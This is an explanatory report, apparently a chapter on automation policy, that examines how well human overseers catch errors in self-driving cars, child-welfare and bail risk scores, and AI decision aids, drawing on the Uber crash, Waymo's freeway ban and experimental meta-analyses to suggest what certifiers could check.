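On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

The car detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, according to KJZZ (2018), a local radio station reporting on the preliminary investigation. It determined that it needed to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic braking. It relied on the operator to step in but had not designed the system to alert her.

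Even an alert 1.3 seconds before impact would probably have come too late, because a driver needs much of that time just to react. At 39 mph, the car's speed when it hit Herzberg, it would cover about 23 metres in 1.3 seconds. Vasquez could have prevented the crash only by seeing Herzberg without an alert.

The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found fault with the operator, the design and the company in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

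Vasquez, the operator, was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact, and began steering 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Police had earlier determined that she was watching a television show.

The software kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and a pedestrian, and it failed to predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Such crossings are foreseeable on almost any city street.

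The investigators blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that usually works. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The investigators traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. They also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing. According to METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019), they asked federal regulators to review test vehicles before allowing them on public roads.

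In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame an accident on the human closest to it, even if that person had limited control over the automated system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. An Observer column reproduced on Memex applies the term to the Uber safety driver, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the pilots of an Air France plane that crashed.

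One could object that Vasquez deserved blame, because watching the road was her job, her brakes worked, and she probably could have prevented the death. Her case therefore differs from that of an operator who gets a false reading and has no way to detect it.

But Uber decided how many people would be in the car, how closely to supervise them and whether the software would alert them, so it had far more control than Vasquez over how likely an operator was to lose attention. An operator can be responsible for looking away even if the company is also responsible for a system in which a single lapse can kill someone. The criminal case dealt only with the operator's responsibility.

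How well drivers supervise affects how much credit regulators should give for their supervision. At Level 2, the driver's presence reduces the maker's reporting duties and makes the driver legally responsible for the car. If drivers supervise badly, the maker still gets most of the benefit of their presence, while drivers and other road users bear many of the consequences. European authorities require the maker to monitor drivers, which returns some of the responsibility to the maker.

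### How long a driver needs

At Level 3, drivers can stop watching until the car signals them to take over. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 75 metres in that time.

Many of those experiments presented urgent situations, and drivers take longer to resume control without time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator, who either monitored the car or read a newspaper. They took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control, and were slower and less consistent when reading. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 700 metres in 26 seconds.

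An average is therefore a poor basis for a safety rule. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. That is enough for most drivers, and the car still has a way to avoid a crash if the driver doesn't respond.

Takeover times also don't apply directly to Level 2, because they are measured from the moment the car alerts the driver to take over. A Level 2 car may not detect its own mistake, so the driver has to notice the problem first, and nothing limits how long that takes.

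Better software can make supervision harder. Suppose a car needs help once every 100 miles and its driver fails to respond one time in 1,000. The car would crash once every 100,000 miles. If an update means the car needs help only once every 10,000 miles, the driver may get out of practice and fail one time in 20. The car would then crash once every 200,000 miles. In this invented example, software that needs help 100 times less often makes the car only twice as safe.

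### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence that partial automation prevents real-world crashes, and its president compared the technology to a convenience feature such as heated seats (IIHS, 2024).

The clearest evidence comes from BMW and Nissan cars. An institute affiliated with IIHS analysed insurance claims for these vehicles, and IIHS then compared their police-reported crash rates in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. According to Work Truck, a trade publication, the researcher focused on crashes that the systems should help prevent, such as hitting the car in front or drifting out of a lane, and found no additional safety benefit.

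She could not tell whether the systems were switched on at the time of each crash, so a benefit might be too diluted to show up. Edmunds, a car-buying guide, also notes that the vehicles were five to 11 years old and that newer systems may work better. The study is therefore weak evidence about Tesla's current software, but it does show that regulators shouldn't assume a driver with automation is safer than a driver alone.

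### Waymo's cars without a driver

Waymo runs Level 4 taxis with nobody behind the wheel. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

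Waymo produced this analysis itself, and the size of the reduction depends on which human drivers it uses for comparison. But the reduction is so large that a moderately different comparison would probably still show one. The evidence on deaths is weaker, since average US drivers would have only about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles.

Waymo's cars do much worse in some unusual situations. They repeatedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways, so the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It resumed the rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed zone near San Francisco, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

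California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in every market, though it is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel. By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, both on the same day, and one still had no fix.

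Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. If so, they fall outside the federal order's definition of a crash and would not be reportable even under its strictest thresholds. Many of the problems federal regulators described in a July letter to developers also fall outside that definition. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), these included driverless cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. A patient can die because an ambulance was delayed, but Waymo's count of injury crashes would not include that death.

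### Whether the absence of a human adds risk

Waymo's record is hard to reconcile with a rule that always treats a missing human as extra risk. Its cars appear to injure far fewer people than human drivers do, while supervised systems have shown no clear benefit. This doesn't prove that supervision is useless, because Waymo's technology is much more capable than the systems in the older BMWs and Nissans. Nobody has run a large comparison of the same software with and without a supervising driver.

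A human driver would probably have recognised most of the freeway closures. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a television station that automated cars often can't understand context. Removing the driver therefore adds a particular kind of risk, even if it also removes drunk, tired and distracted driving.

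California responded by barring the cars from the roads where they had made these mistakes and letting them continue on city streets. Restricting where the cars can drive is often better than requiring a supervisor everywhere, because it deals directly with the situations the software handles badly and doesn't depend on someone staying alert through thousands of uneventful miles.

Strict rules for driverless cars still make sense, because nobody on board can correct a mistake and every car in a fleet may repeat it. The case for lighter reporting at Level 2 is much weaker. Regulators could apply the same crash-reporting thresholds to Level 2 and driverless cars, and require makers to report miles driven with the system on. They could also ask makers of supervised systems how often drivers correct a dangerous mistake in time and how often they override the car when it is right. Cars that already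 monitor their drivers' eyes could supply much of that data.

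## Child-welfare screening and bail decisions, where officials can override a score

Officials who screen reports of child neglect or set bail usually have more time than a driver to question a system's output, and they often know things about a case that a risk score leaves out. In studies of thousands of their real decisions, some officials made up for a faulty tool, while others overrode a score without measurable benefit or in ways that widened racial gaps.

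### What Allegheny County's call screeners see

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners help decide whether the county should investigate a report about a family. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate most other reports, which mainly concern neglect. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for these reports. The tool uses county records, such as earlier reports and jail stays, to predict whether a court will remove a child from the home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again.

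The tool gives each family a score from 1 to 20, based on the child at highest risk. The screener gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then makes the final decision. The table shows the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described. The cut-offs have changed over time.

| Score and children | What the screener sees | Default |
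|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", but no number | Investigate |
| 1–12, with all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", but no number | Dismiss |
| Anything else | The score | None |

Staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to dismiss a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026). The investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

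Staff often override the default, but estimates of how often vary widely. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) implies that staff dismissed 39% of the reports that the tool marked for automatic investigation between December 2016 and November 2018. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) puts the figure at 21% for a similar period, but it counts children instead of reports, which may explain part of the difference. A certifier who asks for an override rate should therefore also ask how the agency calculated it.

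### When the tool showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so some families got the wrong score. Most of these scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. Using data on 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score screeners saw and what they did.

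Screeners used the tool. After its launch, the county investigated 71% of reports whose correct score called for automatic investigation, up from 58% before. The share of all reports it investigated stayed at about 45%.

But screeners still used their own judgment when the score was wrong. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they opened investigations into almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families with understated scores and to only 15% of the others. Since investigators did not see the score, the difference is good evidence that the screeners had noticed real problems.

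Screeners were worse at noticing overstated risk. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked for automatic investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval and the fear of leaving a child in danger may help explain why they investigated so many of the mistakenly marked reports.

The fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. The recalculated score is only what the model should have shown, and it may also be a bad prediction. This kind of error was also unusually easy to catch, because screeners could still see the correct records and had experience deciding without a score. If the model had the right records but gave too much weight to an old arrest, nothing on the screen would look wrong.

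### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family that scored 15 or more. The policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' decisions was 9 points.

In April 2022, the county told the researchers that it used a different dataset and sent them a corrected one. The table shows the results from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

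| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held, but the threshold of 15 became harder to justify. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because it led to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions. But in the corrected data, the score alone would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, compared with 47% for the workers. A fairer test uses a stricter threshold, investigating only the children whom the tool marked for automatic investigation. The gap would then have been 11.7 points, still larger than the workers' gap.

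In the first analysis, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer claim that either the score or the workers are more accurate.

Interviews with workers suggest how they narrowed the gap. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who checked a parent's criminal record only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought a prison term from ten years earlier had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

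Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They instead compared decisions before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, reports about Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by about 3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from the home by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Rittenhouse and colleagues disclosed in a 2024 working paper that two of the three researchers built the tool under contract with the county.

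The two findings are compatible, because workers and the tool together could have a smaller gap than either alone. Before-and-after results help a county decide whether to adopt the tool. A certifier deciding how much credit the workers deserve needs the comparison that Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss, because it estimates what would happen without the workers.

A smaller gap between groups also doesn't prove that workers made fewer mistakes. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in danger, for example because poverty raises the risk of maltreatment. To count mistakes, researchers need to know what happened to the children, which they often can't find out.

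### The outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime after release. If a screener dismisses a report, a court is less likely to remove the child, so the dismissal can look right simply because nobody investigated. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The Allegheny studies deal with it in different ways:

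- De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly compare decisions with the recalculated score. This shows whether screeners noticed faulty scores, but not whether they protected children.
- Cheng and colleagues use what actually happened, such as whether a court removed the child within two years. If the score called for an investigation but a worker dismissed the report, this can make the score look wrong when it was right.
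- Rittenhouse and colleagues also use removals to identify mistakes. To separate the tool's effect on removals from other changes over time, they compare neglect reports with abuse reports, which the county always investigates.

A randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in Larimer County, Colorado, measured whether children went to hospital with an injury, an outcome that doesn't depend on an investigation. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that giving workers a risk score reduced these hospitalisations. The trial's paper, *Better Together?* (2025), also found a smaller racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. But only 4% of the children in the county's system were Black, so this result may not carry over to Allegheny, where about half of the reports involve a Black child.

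### Judges with and without a score in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a bail score called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomised trial. The score uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. For two and a half years, judges received the assessment for half of the eligible defendants, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

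Randomisation gets around much of the selection problem. The example below uses invented figures for 1,000 defendants in each group.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 560 | 580 |
| Released, new crime | 180 | 190 |
| Cash bail | 260 | 230 |

Nobody knows how many of the defendants given cash bail would have committed no crime if released. But because defendants were randomly assigned to the two groups, the total number who would commit no crime if released, *N*, should be about the same in both. Judges imposed unnecessary bail on *N* − 560 people when they didn't have the score and on *N* − 580 when they did, so the score prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever *N* is. It also led to 10 more releases that ended in a crime, so there were 10 fewer errors overall.

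*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that judges in the real trial agreed with the score-based recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 76% after seeing it. Seeing it did not significantly change their error rate for any of the three outcomes.

The trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well such decisions would have done. Even so, relying on the score alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' decisions did. The score alone also had a higher error rate for violent crime.

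Whether the judges' decisions are better depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judges preferable if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, they found the judges preferable if unnecessary bail is at least about a third as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Below these values, the data did not show which was better.

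The judges therefore deserve some credit, but not for checking the score well, because they did about equally well without it and seeing a recommendation did not make them noticeably better at overriding wrong ones. A certifier could reasonably conclude that judges should make these decisions, but not that a judge's review makes the score safe.

These results come from 1,891 first arrests in interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the trial's final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

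### Harsher judges in Utah and uneven ones in Kentucky

The same assessment was received very differently in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial there with 9,855 cases. Utah judges make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. The file contains the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and judges can also search online for a criminal record.

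In Wisconsin, the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions. In Utah, the judges were harsher and required cash bail in about 72% of the cases where they saw a recommendation to release. Among defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, 14.8% of those required to post cash bail were later arrested for a new crime, compared with 11.8% of those whom judges released. The difference might mean judges recognised riskier people, but it doesn't show that bail was the right decision for them.

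To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Imai and colleagues assume that they have all the information that could have influenced both the judge and the outcome. This assumption is more plausible than usual because they obtained the same files the judges read. They also point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do without bail, not whether bail would prevent it. A judge can therefore be right to reject a recommendation of bail even if the prediction behind it is accurate.

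Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after the state introduced a risk score. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. According to Cheng and colleagues, the resulting decisions had a larger racial gap than either the judges' earlier decisions or the recommendations alone.

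### Evidence on newer AI

These scores are much simpler than current AI systems. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model. They gave it the facts behind each Dane County score and asked it to choose between release and bail. It chose bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did and made more errors overall. This is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, especially since Llama 3 was given only one prompt and about a dozen facts per person. But even a much better model would lack information about what a defendant said in court unless someone supplied it.

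In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. That could change as officials start using language models that can read whole files. These models would make better use of the evidence, but they would also leave officials with less of an advantage from knowing things the tool doesn't. Officials who read only the model's summary could lose that advantage entirely.

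### When overriding helped

Canada's questionnaire would probably count all these arrangements as partial automation, even though the officials' contributions differed greatly. None of the studies randomly varied the officials' working conditions, so the explanations below are plausible but unproven.

Access to information independent of the score is the best-supported explanation for why some officials override it well. Allegheny's child-welfare screeners had the details of the call and could look up correct records when the score was wrong. Utah's judges had much less information when deciding bail, although it isn't clear that their overrides were worse.

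*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had made decisions before the tool existed. This doesn't show that the less experienced workers made worse decisions. But if the senior workers were better at noticing faulty scores, an agency could lose that ability as they retire.

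Time probably helps, since screeners need it to open the records, but none of these studies measured its effect.

Officials need the authority to override a score, but that authority is clearly not enough, since the judges had plenty of it. It can also be weaker in practice than on paper. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) says that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgement. But according to the department's own 2024 account, some screeners told Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), that they felt pressure to follow the score, and others were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

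### What a certifier could verify in advance

Before an agency launches a tool, a certifier could check several of these conditions directly:

- **Information.** Officials can open the original records, and these don't pass through the same database query as the tool's inputs. Otherwise, one fault could corrupt both.
- **Order of work.** Officials record their own recommendation before they see the score.
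- **Effort.** Rejecting a score takes about as much work as accepting it. If it needs a supervisor's approval, a supervisor is available.
- **Training.** New staff practise deciding cases without the tool.

The certifier could also plant wrong scores in closed cases, as in the test suggested for the bank's loan officers, and report the results separately for new and experienced workers. The planted errors should include bad predictions as well as missing data, and should overstate risk as often as they understate it.

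Such a test can't fully show whether overrides lead to better outcomes, because for many of the closed cases nobody knows what would have happened under the other decision. To learn more, the certifier could make the certificate provisional and require a pilot like Dane County's, in which officials see the score for a random half of cases. The agency should track an outcome it can observe whatever the official decides, such as hospital visits for injuries. It should also compare overrides by race and office, since a good average could hide a pattern like Kentucky's.

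## What experiments show about people checking AI

None of the child-welfare or bail studies included cases decided by the score alone. In a laboratory, researchers can compare how people alone, an AI system alone, and people who see the system's answers perform on the same task.

### Beating the person or beating the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers, and kept the 74 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers yielded 370 effects because many experiments tried several arrangements or measured several outcomes.

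An effect here is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, which lets researchers combine results measured in different units. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A negative effect means people working with AI did worse than the baseline.

| People with AI, compared with | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
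| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, when that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People did much better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

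One team in the sample found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with using the AI alone, human review raised the error rate from 27% to 31% on hotel reviews and lowered it from 27% to 10% on birds.

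The vendor of the hotel-review tool could truthfully advertise that it made people 14 points more accurate. That would be a good reason to give people the tool, but it wouldn't justify rating the tool as safer because people check it, since the people checking it made its results worse. A discount for human checking should depend on how the person and the AI together compare with the AI alone. For systems that outperform their reviewers, that difference is the −0.54 in the table.

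Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This judgement mattered a lot because a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied.

The result for creation tasks, such as writing a text, is less certain because it is based on only 34 effects. It is also less relevant to certification, because a person who supplies an idea and lets the AI fill in the routine parts is doing a different job from a loan officer who approves or rejects a recommendation.

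### What the averages leave out

The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers (people paid to do short online tasks). The type of participant made no significant difference, but a brief experiment can't show how well an expert oversees a system after using it every day for years.

The analysis also measures average performance, so it can miss the value of reviewers who prevent a few very serious errors. The baseline is slightly too high because it is whichever of the two did better in the same data, and that result may be partly due to chance.

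The AI systems in the sample are also old. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the analysis found no overall gain or loss for studies from 2022 and 2023, which raised the possibility that the loss was disappearing.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI in October, using 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the effects could contribute to the second figure, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Over 90% of the effects therefore measure only whether AI helps people and can't show whether people make AI safer.

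The −0.35 figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the newest models. Stronger models should outperform their reviewers more often, and the 2024 analysis found the losses when that happened.

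People and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, though only three experiments in the earlier analysis assigned the parts in advance. The Swedish mammography trial, where software selected which images a second radiologist should read, is consistent with this finding. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such patterns don't show what caused the better results.

### Professionals warned about a biased adviser

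The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and, in a separate game, decided how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. The professionals earned more by picking people who had solved more sums or repaid more money.

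About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model, which discriminated, about as often as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women, whereas those with the generic model tended to favour men and those with the fair model showed no gender preference. The generic model also influenced choices against Italians, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias.

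Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The model's bias still affected whom they chose, because overrides reduce discrimination only if people override the discriminatory recommendations. Most of the professionals would also have earned significantly more money by following either model every time.

One limitation is that the professionals were paid for finding productive applicants, not for preventing discrimination, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two (about 91% against 85%). In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Overseers with a specific duty to look for discrimination might do better, but a warning was not enough. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI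 interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Checking court filings against quoted evidence

A more favourable result comes from default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The Los Angeles County court reviews as many as 30,000 requests a year in debt cases, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

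Researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that checks seven legal requirements. For each one, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the relevant passages, with links to the original pages. The researchers then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

| Who reviewed | Average accuracy across the seven requirements |
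|---|---|
| Students alone | 88.4% |
| Assistant alone | 92.7% |
| Students with the assistant | 93.7% |

The assistant made students 25.9% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%. Students using the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Their error rate was about 6.3%, compared with about 7.3% for the assistant alone. But this difference was not statistically significant, so the study is much better evidence that the assistant helps reviewers than that reviewers make the assistant more accurate.

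The design probably helped because each question is narrow and the answer is usually in the file. Finding the date of the last payment in 55 pages is slow, while checking a quoted sentence takes seconds. Students with the assistant made 47% fewer errors on this requirement. A quotation also lets the reviewer check the fact itself instead of judging whether the reasoning sounds convincing. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations people could check against evidence reduced this problem.

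Both groups used the same checklist, so the study can't show how much the checklist contributed. Citations also don't show what the assistant missed. If the assistant quotes one payment date and overlooks a page with a different one, the quotation will look correct. A reviewer would have to search the rest of the file to find the other date, and the assistant saves time by making that search seem unnecessary.

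### Being able to tell and being ready to override

Signal detection theory helps explain these results. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. In this model, wrong outputs look more suspicious to a reviewer on average, but some look fine, and some right ones look odd.

*Sensitivity* is how different right and wrong outputs look to the reviewer. The *criterion* is how suspicious an output has to look before the reviewer overrides it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, explains that the distinction matters because accuracy can change either when a judge gets better at telling right outputs from wrong ones or when the judge becomes more suspicious.

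The loan officers in the first section corrected 40% of wrong outputs and overturned 2% of right ones. The table shows what would happen if they became more or less willing to override but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. It assumes that their suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs.

| Readiness to override | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors after review, if the model is wrong in 10% of cases | Errors after review, if it is wrong in 1% of cases |
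|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| As before | 40% | 2% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| Higher | 60% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| Much higher | 80% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 16.9% |

Officers who correct 80% of errors are no more perceptive than officers who correct 40%, though they seem twice as good, and they make both models' results much worse. With the good model, these officers do best by overriding almost nothing, which lowers the error rate only from 1% to about 0.98%. To do much better, they need higher sensitivity (the distance between the two curves' averages, in units of their spread), for example from evidence the model didn't have. If their sensitivity rose from 1.8 to 3, they could lower the error rate to about 0.63%.

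**Rare errors** mostly seem to change the criterion, so that people need more evidence before they suspect an error. That would explain why misses rose while false alarms fell in the first section's blood-cell experiment. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, note that when people detect less during a long watch, either sensitivity or the criterion may have changed. Many common tests produce too few false alarms to show which.

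When defects are rare, a smaller share of a reviewer's rejections is also correct, even if the reviewer is no less accurate. In the default-judgment study, students with the assistant wrongly rejected about 13% of the filings whose last payment date was in order. Defects in this date were fairly common (32 in 204 reviews), so 57% of all rejections over the date were correct. Students wrongly rejected only about 6% of filings with a sound chain of title, the record of who has owned the debt, but there were only six such defects in 204 reviews, so 21% of all rejections over the chain of title were correct. A reviewer who learns that about four out of five suspicions are baseless may well stop raising them.

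**Workload** probably reduces sensitivity, because a reviewer who hasn't opened the file has little evidence to tell good outputs from bad ones. It may also raise the criterion, since accepting an output is usually quicker than challenging it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias gets worse when people have more to think about.

The Los Angeles court rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests for failing the requirements checked in the audit, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Students without the assistant rejected 73% of filings with such defects, but also 18% of filings without them. The students had a checklist and more time than court staff, and either may explain the difference. A reviewer who never rejects anything gives no evidence of being able to detect defects, so the court's record doesn't show whether its staff overlooked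 the defects or saw them and let them pass.

Recchia and colleagues tested a possible remedy for automation bias by having people read arguments for both possible answers to difficult questions. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. People could show this pattern if they became more willing to disagree with the model, even if they got no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

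*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a related concern that Article 14 may encourage providers to design systems whose overseers correct too much. A certifier who tests overseers only on planted errors would reward this overcorrection.

Better models may also make sensitivity harder to achieve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and found that people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

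### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure, so the policies make flawed tools look acceptable and agencies adopt tools they should have fixed or rejected.

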